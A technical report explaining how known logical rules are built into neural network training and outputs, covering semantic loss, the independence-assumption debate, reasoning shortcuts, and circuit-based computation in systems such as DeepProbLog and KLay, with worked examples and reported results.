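# Enforcing Known Logical Constraints on Neural Network Outputs, and What Happens When the Constraints Are Not Known

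## Logical rules and neural network outputs

Neural networks learn from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a set of labels. People often know facts about the output before training starts. For example, a picture of a cat is also a picture of an animal, and the stretches of road in a planned route must connect. An ordinary network has to learn such facts from its training data, and it often fails to. Neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic logic, has methods that take these facts as logical formulas and build them into the network's training or structure. Such a formula, called a constraint or rule, allows some combinations of output values and forbids the rest.

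### How separately predicted labels contradict each other

A network that assigns several labels to one image usually has one output unit per label. Each unit produces a number between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the label applies, and the system returns every label whose number exceeds a cut-off, often 0.5. (When exactly one label can apply, networks commonly end in a softmax instead, a function that divides a total probability of 1 among the labels.) The units share internal layers, so they can learn that two labels tend to occur together, but the system makes the final decision on each label without comparing it with the others.

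Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured how often networks break such rules in driving videos. They used 22 videos of about eight minutes each, in which every box around a road user or traffic light has some of 41 labels. They wrote 243 rules about which labels can occur together, then tested six video-recognition networks trained on the labels but not the rules. All six broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9. One of the more accurate networks broke more rules than a less accurate one. Some of the failures are milder. Two of the rules require labels (every box needs an agent, and every agent except a traffic light needs a location), so with a high cut-off a box can fail because it has too few. Outright contradictions also occur. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*,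 show one of the networks labelling a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next.

Numerical predictions can also contradict each other. In the same paper, Giunchiglia and colleagues used health records from UK Biobank, a large British cohort study, to train separate models to predict a patient's risk of diabetes within one year, two years, and so on up to ten. The risk over ten years cannot be lower than the risk over five. Yet for more than 99% of patients, both the neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, predicted a risk that fell at some point as the period grew longer. Two simpler methods, logistic regression and random forests, did this for about 20% of patients.

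Large vision-language models, which process images and text together, can also break logical rules. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) describes models that often name the species of a plant or animal correctly but get its genus, family or order wrong, even though the species determines all three.

### Formulas and valid assignments

Propositional logic can express most of the rules in this field. Its variables are statements that are either true or false, such as "the image shows a cat", and its formulas combine variables with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). An assignment gives every variable a truth value, and it is valid for a formula if it makes the formula true. Two formulas are equivalent if they have the same valid assignments, even if they are written differently.

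The rule "cat implies animal", or cat → animal, fails in one case only: when cat is true and animal is false. The formula ¬cat ∨ animal fails in exactly that case too, so the two are equivalent. The second version is a clause, meaning a string of variables or negated variables joined by "or". A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a set of clauses joined by "and". Every propositional formula has an equivalent in this form, and many automatic solvers expect it as input. The rule that exactly one of three labels A, B and C applies, for instance, becomes

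(A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (¬B ∨ ¬C),

where the first clause demands at least one label and the other three forbid any pair. Of the eight possible assignments, three are valid. Rules can narrow the possibilities much further than this. The 41 labels of ROAD-R allow 2⁴¹ combinations, about 2.2 trillion, and the 243 rules leave 4,985,868 of them, roughly one in 440,000.

Some methods accept rules in first-order logic, where a single rule can apply to all objects. An example is "for every image x, if x shows a shark, then x shows a fish." Replacing x with a particular image makes the rule propositional, and nearly all neuro-symbolic systems compute on rules in this propositional form.

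Suppose a network is given a blurry photograph and outputs p(cat) = 0.7 and p(animal) = 0.4. Many methods make the independence assumption, which treats the labels as independent given the image, so the probability of a combination of labels is the product of the separate probabilities. With two labels there are four combinations.

| Cat | Animal | Probability | Valid under cat → animal? |
|---|---|---|---|
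| true | true | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | yes |
| true | false | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | no |
| false | true | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | yes |
| false | false | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | yes |

The most likely combination, a cat that is not an animal, is the only one that breaks the rule. A cut-off at 0.5 also selects this combination. The probabilities of the three valid combinations add up to 0.58, which is the probability that the rule holds. Much of the mathematics in this field consists of computing such totals when there are far more than four combinations.

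The independence assumption is only part of the problem. If every cat is an animal, p(animal) can never be lower than p(cat), so no joint distribution with p(cat) = 0.7 and p(animal) = 0.4 can satisfy the rule. At least 0.3 of the probability has to fall on the forbidden row, where cat is true and animal is false. Independence is also a modelling choice, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, and some neuro-symbolic systems let one variable depend directly on another.

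### Where a rule can act

A rule can enter the system through the training loss, the number that training minimizes, which ordinarily measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adds a second term, the semantic loss, which grows as the probability that the rule holds (0.58 for the photograph) shrinks. A weight on this term sets how much the rule counts relative to the labels. After training, the network runs exactly as it did before, with no extra computation. The rule is a soft constraint, meaning that training penalizes violations but the network can still label a new picture a cat and not an animal.

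A rule that must never fail belongs in the output layer. A constraint layer makes the rule a hard constraint by giving the forbidden row a probability of zero, so the most likely remaining answer for the photograph is "cat and animal". The outputs of a finished network can also be corrected from outside, which is useful for a company that has bought a model and cannot retrain it.

A logic program can also derive the answer from the network's other predictions. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this differs from using a rule as a constraint, with the example of an alarm that must go off when there is a burglary or an earthquake. When the rule is a constraint, one network predicts burglaries from a camera, another predicts earthquakes from a seismic sensor, and a third predicts the alarm from both sources. The loss penalises them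 whenever the alarm prediction disagrees with the other two. If the rule instead defines the alarm, the third network is unnecessary, because the program computes the alarm from the burglary and earthquake predictions and so cannot disagree with them.

The computation is another sum over assignments. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the alarm in which a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.05. The alarm goes off if both happen (0.005), if only the burglary does (0.095) or if only the earthquake does (0.045), so its probability is 0.145. If neural networks supply the two input probabilities, training can adjust both networks using examples labelled only "alarm", without labels for burglaries or earthquakes. Variables such as burglary and earthquake, which the networks predict and the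 rules use, are called concepts.

Mixing up the two readings leads to mistakes. The constraint cat → animal allows animals that are not cats. If "animal if cat" were the only line of a logic program, p(animal) would be 0.7 and a dog would not be an animal, because anything the program cannot derive counts as false.

### Early work and the wave from 2016

Researchers were building rules into neural networks long before deep learning. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) traces the idea back to KBANN, a 1989 system that turned if-then rules into the structure of a network. Known facts became input units, intermediate conclusions hidden units, and final conclusions output units. Ordinary training then refined the network. KBANN's rules related inputs to outputs, while most later work has constrained how the outputs relate to each other.

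That approach draws heavily on structured prediction, the part of machine learning that deals with outputs made of many connected parts. In *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks* (2004), Roth and Yih trained one classifier to recognise people, places and organisations in news sentences and another to recognise relations such as "lives in", which needs a person and a place. When the separate classifiers got a relation right, they still mislabelled one of the two names between 5% and 25% of the time. Roth and Yih then kept the classifiers unchanged and searched for the most probable joint labelling that satisfied the constraints. This ruled out incoherent answers and also improved accuracy. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 77.9 to 80.1 for places and from 48.2 to 56.2 for the relation "located in".

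Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012), in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*, turned this into a general scheme. Each candidate output receives a score from the trained model, minus a penalty for every constraint it violates. A finite penalty lets a strong enough score override the constraint, and an infinite one makes the constraint hard. (They call the finite kind soft even though it acts at prediction time, a wider use of the word than the one in this report.)

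From about 2016, researchers applied the same ideas to deep networks. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) gave each rule a confidence, again using infinity for a hard rule. Under one of their rules, a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B. At each training step, they adjusted the network's predictions to fit the rules, then trained the network to match both these adjusted predictions, called the teacher, and the true labels. Infinite confidence forces only the teacher to obey a rule, so the trained network can still break it. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) replaced true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that a network could train on the formulas themselves. The semantic loss and DeepProbLog, which feeds neural predictions into a probabilistic logic program, followed in 2018.

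The 2022 survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues groups work in the field by its aim: better accuracy, learning from less data, or guaranteed compliance with the rules. The evidence for these three benefits is uneven. Xu and colleagues gave a network 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, many more without labels, and the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38%. A standard technique that only rewards confident predictions reached 96.27% on the same task, so most of the gain seems to come from making confident predictions about unlabelled images. With labels for the whole training set, the rule made practically no difference (99.34% against 99.36%).

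On the driving videos, Giunchiglia and colleagues' best network used the rules both in the loss and on the output. Its average precision rose slightly, from 30.78 to 31.81, and its rate of rule-breaking fell from at least 92% to zero. Of these two gains, the construction guarantees only compliance, whatever the data. In 2026, Marra and colleagues still list smaller models and smaller training sets as a research hypothesis.

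### What the methods take as known

All of these methods assume that four things are known in advance: the vocabulary of symbols, what each symbol refers to, the formulas, and where and how strongly the formulas hold.

A rule can refer only to what is in its vocabulary. ROAD-R has 41 labels, none of them for a police officer directing traffic, so no rule over those labels can mention one. Research that relaxes the other assumptions often still assumes that the vocabulary is given. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write the formulas, but gave them the complete list of variables with their names and meanings.

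However, an output's name does not determine what it detects. Symbol grounding is the link between a symbol in a formula and the things in the input that activate it. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If training checks only whether the car stops, the "red light" output may also come to respond to pedestrians, and every decision will still be right. This is called a reasoning shortcut. The risk is smaller for the cat and animal outputs, as long as the training images have both labels. Hard constraints do not prevent reasoning shortcuts, because a constraint layer makes the outputs satisfy the formula regardless of what they detect.

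The formulas usually come from an expert, who can make them too strict, so that they exclude correct answers, or too permissive, so that they allow incorrect ones. Writing them need not take much work. ROAD-R reports that the effort of writing 243 rules was negligible compared with that of labelling the videos.

They took more care in deciding how far to trust a rule. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. They also dropped the rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the car, which is surely true, because some wrong labels in the dataset violated it. The remaining rules held for every labelled box in those 22 videos, but they may not always hold on the road. Even a sound rule can have exceptions that its author did not write down. In a second task that Marconato and colleagues describe, the car may go through a red light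 in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way, so a hard constraint to stop at every red light would forbid the right decision.

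## Semantic loss: penalising the probability of breaking a rule

For the blurry photograph, the rule cat → animal holds with probability 0.58. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. For a formula α over the variables X₁ to Xₙ, and a network that gives them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Xu and colleagues define it, up to a constant factor, as

L(α, p) = −log Σ_{x ⊨ α} ( ∏_{i: Xᵢ true in x} pᵢ × ∏_{i: Xᵢ false in x} (1 − pᵢ) ).

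The sum runs over the valid assignments x of the formula (x ⊨ α means that x makes α true). For each assignment, the first product multiplies the probabilities pᵢ of the variables that are true in x, and the second multiplies the probabilities 1 − pᵢ of the variables that are false. Their product is the probability of x under the independence assumption. Summing these probabilities is called weighted model counting, and circuits make it feasible for formulas with too many valid assignments to list. Taking the negative logarithm gives a loss that is 0 when the total probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

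For the photograph, the loss is −log 0.58 = 0.545 (all examples here use natural logarithms). If the network had given "animal" 0.95 instead of 0.4, the forbidden row would have probability 0.035 and the loss would be 0.036. Below, w is the weight of the semantic loss relative to the ordinary loss on the labels.

### The axioms

Many other functions are zero when a rule holds and positive when it fails. Xu and colleagues justify theirs with a list of axioms, properties that any such loss should have. Four of them carry most of the intuition:

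- **Monotonicity.** A stricter rule never has a lower loss. "Cat and animal" is stricter than "cat implies animal", because it allows only one of the three valid rows. Its loss on the photograph is −log 0.28 = 1.27.
- **Identity.** If a formula fixes the value of every variable, and the network outputs exactly those values, the loss is zero.
- **Label-literal correspondence.** For a formula that consists of one variable, such as "cat", the loss is proportional to −log p(cat). This is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for a label, so an ordinary label is a very short rule.
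- **Differentiability.** The loss changes smoothly with each probability, so training can follow its slope.

Monotonicity also explains why the loss does not depend on how a rule is written. If two formulas are equivalent, each implies the other, so their losses must be equal. The loss for ¬cat ∨ animal is therefore also 0.545. Fuzzy logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic operations, generally lacks this property.

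These four axioms do not determine the function. For their uniqueness theorem, Xu and colleagues add several axioms and drop differentiability, which then follows from the rest. For example, an always-true formula must have zero loss, and the loss of two rules about separate variables must be the sum of their losses. The last axiom requires that, for some constant K and any two rules that cannot both hold, the value of K^(−L) for "one or the other holds" is the sum of its values for the two rules. K^(−L) then obeys the laws of probability, and the loss above is the only one that satisfies all the axioms, up to a constant factor.

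The axiom about separate variables amounts to the independence assumption, since adding losses means multiplying probabilities. The theorem therefore shows that the semantic loss is the only reasonable choice if we already assume the outputs are independent, but it doesn't justify that assumption.

### Two ways to satisfy the same rule

Write c for p(cat) and a for p(animal). The only forbidden row has probability c(1 − a), so the loss is −log(1 − c(1 − a)). Its derivatives are

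∂L/∂c = (1 − a) / (1 − c(1 − a)) = 0.6 / 0.58 ≈ +1.03,

∂L/∂a = −c / (1 − c(1 − a)) = −0.7 / 0.58 ≈ −1.21.

Training moves against the derivative, so it lowers "cat" and raises "animal". If it could change the two probabilities directly, by a tenth of these amounts, they would become 0.60 and 0.52, and the probability that the rule holds would rise from 0.58 to 0.71. (In practice training changes the network's weights, which also affects its output for other pictures.)

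The loss is zero when c = 0 and also when a = 1. If the photograph does show a cat, only a = 1 is correct, but the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. "Animal" moves more than "cat" if c + a starts above 1, as it does here. With p(animal) = 0.2, the derivatives would be +1.82 for c and −1.59 for a, and the main effect of the rule would be to lower p(cat).

If someone has labelled the photograph "cat", the cross-entropy adds −1/0.7 = −1.43 to the derivative for "cat". With w = 1 the total derivative is −0.39, so training now raises both probabilities, even though nobody labelled the photograph "animal".

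### The 2018 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the loss on small networks. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show where a rule adds information that the labels lack. On the handwritten digits described earlier, the exactly-one rule raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 100 labels and barely changed it when every image was labelled. The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in ten classes. Accuracy rose from 69.45% to 86.74% with 100 labels, but hardly changed when every image was labelled (89.87% without the loss and 89.81% with it).

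The rule is useful on unlabelled images because a network that is uncertain about the digit will probably break it. Suppose all ten outputs are 0.1. Under independence, the probability that exactly one is true is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.39, and it approaches 1 only as one output approaches 1 and the others approach 0. The loss therefore pushes the network towards a confident prediction of one digit for every image. The rule doesn't specify which digit, so this works only if the network already favours the correct one. Xu and colleagues therefore expect little benefit without a strong underlying model. The loss also has almost nothing to correct when all the training images are labelled, because the network fits them almost perfectly and its predictions already satisfy the rule.

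A network trained on fully labelled data can still have room to improve when its output has a complicated structure. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its connections removed. The network had 24 outputs, one for each connection in the full grid, and the rule required the chosen connections to form a path between the two points. The dataset had 1,600 examples, 60% of them for training.

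The other task used data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. Given a person's ranking of six kinds, the network had to predict their ranking of the other four. Each of its sixteen outputs stood for a statement such as "this kind is in second place", and the rule required the outputs to form a proper ranking, which only 24 of the 65,536 possible combinations do.

| Task | Semantic loss | Exact match | Consistency | Single outputs correct |
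|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | no | 5.62% | 6.99% | 85.91% |
| Grid paths | yes | 28.51% | 69.89% | 83.14% |
| Sushi rankings | no | 1.01% | 2.72% | 75.78% |
| Sushi rankings | yes | 13.59% | 55.28% | 72.43% |

The last column shows why ordinary training fails here. In a correct sushi ranking, 4 of the 16 outputs are true, so a network that answers "false" everywhere gets 75% of them right but never produces a ranking. The network trained without the rule got barely more than 75% of single outputs right, and its exact match was below the 4.2% expected from guessing at random among the 24 valid rankings. Adding the semantic loss made single outputs slightly less accurate but whole rankings much more accurate.

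Semantic loss is still a soft constraint, and about 30% of the predicted paths and 45% of the rankings remained invalid. The outcome also depends on tuning, with the best weight w being 0.005 for the digits, 0.5 for the paths and 0.25 for the rankings. A later rerun of the sushi task with the same loss reached a consistency of 69.8%.

### Adding confidence among the valid answers

That rerun comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which added a further term to the loss. A network's output can satisfy a rule and still leave the answer uncertain. With p(cat) = 0 and p(animal) = 0.5, for example, the semantic loss is zero, but "animal" and "not animal" are equally likely. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and largest when all answers are equally likely.

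Machine-learning researchers had long trained networks to have low entropy on unlabelled data, but this can make a network confident in a forbidden answer. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compute the entropy over the valid assignments only. They divide the probability of each valid assignment by the total for all of them, and then minimise

H = −Σ_{x ⊨ α} P(x | α) log P(x | α).

For the photograph, the probabilities of the three valid rows become 0.48, 0.21 and 0.31. Their entropy is 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, so the new term would push the network strongly towards one of them.

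Adding this term to the semantic loss raised consistency from 69.9% to 91.6% on the grid paths and from 69.8% to 96.0% on the sushi rankings. Exact match rose much less, from 28.5% to 30.1% on the paths and from 15.0% to 18.2% on the rankings, so most of the newly valid answers were still wrong. The term was more useful for extracting relations between people, places and organisations from text with few labels. With 25 labelled examples per relation, the share of fully correct predictions was 21.65% for ordinary training, 30.78% with the semantic loss and 35.85% with both terms. On a second dataset, of scientific abstracts, the extra term slightly lowered the score with only three or five labelled examples per relation.

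### Why independent outputs lead to overconfidence

Sometimes a network ought to be undecided, because the input does not settle the answer. Take two outputs, A and B, and the rule that exactly one is true. Under the independence assumption, the rule holds with probability

p(A)(1 − p(B)) + p(B)(1 − p(A)).

This equals 1 only if one output is exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. If both are 0.5, it is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. A person can be certain of the rule without knowing which of the two is true, by giving "A and not B" and "B and not A" a probability of 0.5 each. Independent outputs cannot represent this belief. When both are 0.5, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25, including the two forbidden ones, and the loss falls only if one output moves towards 1 and the other towards 0.

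The same happens with the cat rule. Suppose a dark shape in a picture is equally likely to be a cat or a cushion. Then p(cat) and p(animal) should both be 0.5, and the rule is certain to hold, because the shape is either both a cat and an animal or neither. But the semantic loss treats the outputs as independent, so it is 0.288 instead of zero, and training will reduce it by making the network more certain than the picture justifies.

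Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that the problem is general. A network with independent outputs reaches zero semantic loss only if the outputs it sets to exactly 0 or 1 guarantee that the rule holds whatever the other outputs are. For the cat rule, p(cat) must be 0 or p(animal) must be 1. A more restrictive rule requires more outputs to be certain.

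Independence can also make training harder. Under the exactly-one rule, the two zero-loss predictions are isolated points, and any route from one to the other passes through predictions with a higher loss. A network that starts nearer the wrong one tends to end up there. If a model can instead represent any joint distribution over the combinations, the loss is convex in that distribution, so there are no separate valleys to get stuck in. (This is a statement about the probabilities. The loss can still have many valleys as a function of the network's weights.)

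Pushing the network towards certainty did no harm in the 2018 digit experiments, because each image has one right answer and the 100 labels helped the network find it. When the right answer is uncertain, the same push makes the network overconfident, and Ahmed and colleagues' entropy term strengthens that push. Van Krieken and colleagues instead rewarded high entropy among the valid assignments, using a traffic light that must not be red and green at once. When the model treated the outputs as independent, its predictions did not become balanced, and a large enough weight on the entropy left some probability on the forbidden combination. Rewarding entropy helped only when the model could represent dependence between the lights.

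### A dispute about negative examples

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) rejected this diagnosis and attributed the false confidence to training only on examples that satisfy the rule. They represented the two lights by handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained two independent networks using only labels for whether each pair obeyed the rule. The networks learned to recognise all four combinations. When trained without the pairs that broke the rule, they answered "both off" every time, even when both lights were on.

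The experiment shows that negative examples can remove the bias, but many rules have none. Every correctly labelled photograph satisfies cat → animal, so no photograph can serve as a negative example. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires call the version without negative examples a truncated form of Xu and colleagues' loss, but the 2018 definition has no term for negative examples either. More convincingly, they point out that Xu and colleagues added the semantic loss to an ordinary loss on labelled data. The 2024 proofs cover only the semantic loss, and labels can correct some of the errors it would cause by itself.

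In their reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken and colleagues used a task that does have negative examples. A network saw two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and was told only whether they were different. If it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, all its answers are still correct, so this is a reasoning shortcut. In all 20 training runs with independent outputs, the network learned to give the right answers, but in 11 it swapped the digits and was highly confident in the wrong reading. The traffic-light task has no such shortcut, which explains why it had gone well.

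Since the data cannot settle which reading is right, a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of 0.5. A model with one output for each of the four combinations can express this uncertainty, but it learned to do so only when the loss rewarded spreading probability over all the combinations that fit the answer. The reply also accepts that independent outputs can express the truth whenever the input fully determines every concept. They cannot do so when hidden parts of the scene depend on each other.

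### Networks that can represent dependence

The obvious alternative is to have one output for every combination of values, which takes 2ⁿ outputs for n variables. A more compact option is to mix several independent distributions. Two are enough for the exactly-one rule. One puts all its probability on "A and not B", the other puts all of its on "B and not A", and each has a weight of 0.5. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) uses circuits to represent such joint distributions inside a constraint layer. With complicated rules, however, the number of distributions a mixture needs to represent every valid belief can grow exponentially.

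*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), also by van Krieken and colleagues, predicts concepts in steps. All concepts start hidden. The network predicts each one independently, reveals some of its predictions, and then predicts the rest again with the revealed ones as extra input. Under the exactly-one rule, it might first reveal A as true half the time and false the other half. Once A is revealed, the network can predict B with certainty. The predictions within each step are independent, so existing methods for computing with rules still apply, but the final predictions can depend on each other in any way.

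The researchers tested this on addition problems built so that the sums do not reveal which digit is which. A network trained with the semantic loss got 99.62% of the sums right but only 42.88% of the digits, and its confidence in the digits was off by about 71 percentage points on average. The better calibrated of two diffusion versions got 71.16% of the digits right, and its confidence was off by about 5 points. In a driving task, the diffusion model was also better calibrated than DeepProbLog with independent concepts, though its F1 score for the permitted actions was slightly lower (61.67 against 63.71).

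The method also found 97.40% of the shortest paths across 30-by-30 maps, compared with 80.85% for the best competitor that assumes independence. The systems also estimate gradients differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of the independence assumption alone. On ordinary addition, where the digits do not depend on each other and there are no shortcuts, the diffusion model did about as well as its competitors. This would be expected if modelling dependence helps only in tasks that contain it.

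By 2026 the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what counts as a limitation of the field. Marra and colleagues argue that the criticism applies only to models whose designers impose independence. A DeepProbLog program, for example, can make two concepts depend on each other by giving them a shared cause, such as a coin flip that decides whether A or B is true. Van Krieken and colleagues had already conceded this point, but they observe that researchers rarely add such causes because the standard benchmarks come with fixed programs. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) still describes independent outputs trained with the semantic loss as standard practice.

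## Exact and approximate computation of the probability that a rule holds

Adding up the probabilities of the valid assignments is easy for cat → animal, which has only three. The rules of ROAD-R allow almost five million valid assignments, and their probabilities change with every image and every training step.

Weighted model counting includes ordinary counting as a special case. In logic, a "model" is a valid assignment, and the weights here are the probabilities. If each of n variables has probability 0.5 of being true, every assignment has probability 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the probability that the rule holds by 2ⁿ gives the number of valid assignments. A fast method for computing the probability would therefore also be a fast method for counting.

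Counting a formula's valid assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any, and no known method does that in polynomial time for every formula. Counting can be hard even when finding one valid assignment is trivial. A set of rules like cat → animal always holds if every variable is true, but counting the valid assignments of an arbitrary set of such rules is still #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard"), which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. This hardness applies to the worst case, and many rules that people write have a structure that makes counting much easier, which exact methods try to exploit.

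### Turning a formula into a circuit

Suppose exactly one of three labels A, B and C must apply, and a network gives them the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Three assignments are valid:

- only A: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336
- only B: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096
- only C: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

The rule therefore holds with probability 0.488.

Calculating with the formula itself, multiplying for "and" and adding for "or", does not generally give the right probability, so it cannot replace the list. For the four clauses (A ∨ B ∨ C), (¬A ∨ ¬B), (¬A ∨ ¬C) and (¬B ∨ ¬C), it gives 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.18, which is too large to be a probability. Addition counts a case more than once when more than one part of a clause is true. Multiplication is also wrong here, because the clauses share variables and so are not independent. Even with the correct probability for each clause (0.776, 0.82, 0.88 and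 0.94), the product is 0.526 instead of 0.488.

Knowledge compilation rewrites the formula so that the simple arithmetic becomes correct. The rewritten formula has "not" only directly in front of variables, and it has two further properties. Decomposability means that the parts joined by an "and" have no variables in common. Under the independence assumption those parts are then independent, so the probability that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities. Determinism means that no two parts joined by an "or" can be true at once, so the probability that one of them holds is the sum. The exactly-one rule has this equivalent with both properties:

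(A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ ((B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬B ∧ C))).

The innermost terms, B ∧ ¬C and ¬B ∧ C, have probabilities 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which add up to 0.38. Multiplying by 0.4 for ¬A gives 0.152. Adding the 0.336 for "only A" gives 0.488, as before.

Compilers store such a formula as a circuit, a graph in which several later steps can reuse one intermediate result. For the exactly-one rule, we can go through the labels in order and track two probabilities: that none has been true so far, and that exactly one has. After A, they are 0.4 and 0.6. After B, they are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. After C, the second is 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.488. With 1,000 labels, this takes about 3,000 multiplications, whereas listing the valid assignments takes about a million. Xu and colleagues describe the same reduction, from computation proportional to n² to computation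 proportional to n, where n is the number of labels.

Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, because the computer handles each connection once. A second pass in the opposite direction gives the derivatives for training and takes a similar amount of time. However, compiling the formula into a circuit is #P-hard, as Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) point out in *KLay*, and in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the formula. Their circuit for paths on the 4-by-4 grid has 6,610 nodes, and the one for paths across a 12-by-12 map has 1,110,234. Compilation is still worthwhile if the circuit fits in memory, because training can reuse the circuit for every image and change only the input probabilities.

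### DeepProbLog and learning from sums

As with the burglary alarm, a network can learn its concepts through such a circuit from the final answers alone. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced MNIST addition, now the standard test of this. The system sees two images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the only label is their sum, such as 13.

The logic program for this task has one rule:

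addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.

Under the rule, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is X2 + Y2. "Digit" is a neural predicate, meaning that a neural network supplies the probabilities that it is true. For each image, the network assigns probabilities to the ten digits that sum to 1.

Suppose the label is 3. DeepProbLog first collects every case of the rule that gives this sum and runs the network on both images. It then writes the cases as a propositional formula (0 and 3, or 1 and 2, or 2 and 1, or 3 and 0), compiles the formula into a circuit and evaluates it. If p and q are the network's probabilities for the first and second image, the result is

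P(sum = 3) = p(0)q(3) + p(1)q(2) + p(2)q(1) + p(3)q(0).

Training raises this probability. Its derivative with respect to p(1) is q(2), so the more certain the network is that the second image shows a 2, the more strongly training pushes it to read the first as a 1. Some sums leave no doubt, since only two zeros make 0 and only two nines make 18. The others narrow down the possibilities, and over many pairs the network learns to recognise all ten digits. (The known sum is essential: if the sum were a third unlabelled image, reading every image as 0 would satisfy the rule.)

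Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary image network that classified each pair directly into one of the 19 possible sums. The ordinary network learned more slowly and was less accurate. It also could not handle longer numbers, whereas DeepProbLog could add three-digit numbers after a small change to the program, reusing the network it had trained on single digits.

In another experiment, the program was a sorting algorithm that left out the decision of when to swap two numbers, which a network had to learn. After training only on lists of two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error. Training on longer lists was possible but slower. The system took 11 seconds to reach perfect accuracy on lists of eight when trained on lists of two, and 245 seconds when trained on lists of six.

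The computation needed for addition grows even faster. There are 6 ways to make 13 from two digits and 64 ways to make 135 from two two-digit numbers. Each extra digit multiplies the number of ways by about ten, so there are around 10¹⁵ ways for 15-digit numbers.

This growth comes from the way the program is written. Someone who adds from right to left has to remember only the carry, so a well-designed circuit for a given sum needs the same number of extra gates for each extra digit. DeepProbLog's program works out both complete numbers before adding them, so it has to consider every pair of numbers with the right sum. Multi-digit addition therefore measures how well a general method performs when it isn't told to add digit by digit, rather than how hard it is to add long numbers.

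### Faster circuits and fewer proofs

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most neural networks, are fast when applying one operation to many numbers at once. Compiled circuits are too irregular for this, and many systems evaluated them one gate at a time. KLay sorts the gates into layers by their height above the inputs. It merges duplicate gates and adds gates that pass a value on unchanged, so that each layer needs only the results of the layer below. A GPU can then compute each layer in one step.

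KLay is exact, because it carries out the same sums and products as before. For the circuit with 1.1 million nodes and a batch of 128 examples, computing the probabilities and their derivatives one gate at a time took 12.2 seconds on a CPU and 19.3 seconds on a GPU. KLay took 0.073 seconds on the same GPU, about as long as the neural network itself. On addition with two-digit numbers, one pass through the training data took 1.25 seconds with KLay and 323 seconds with DeepProbLog, partly because KLay handles many examples together, which DeepProbLog cannot do. The circuit still grows with the length of the numbers, from 776 nodes for one-digit addition to 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three.

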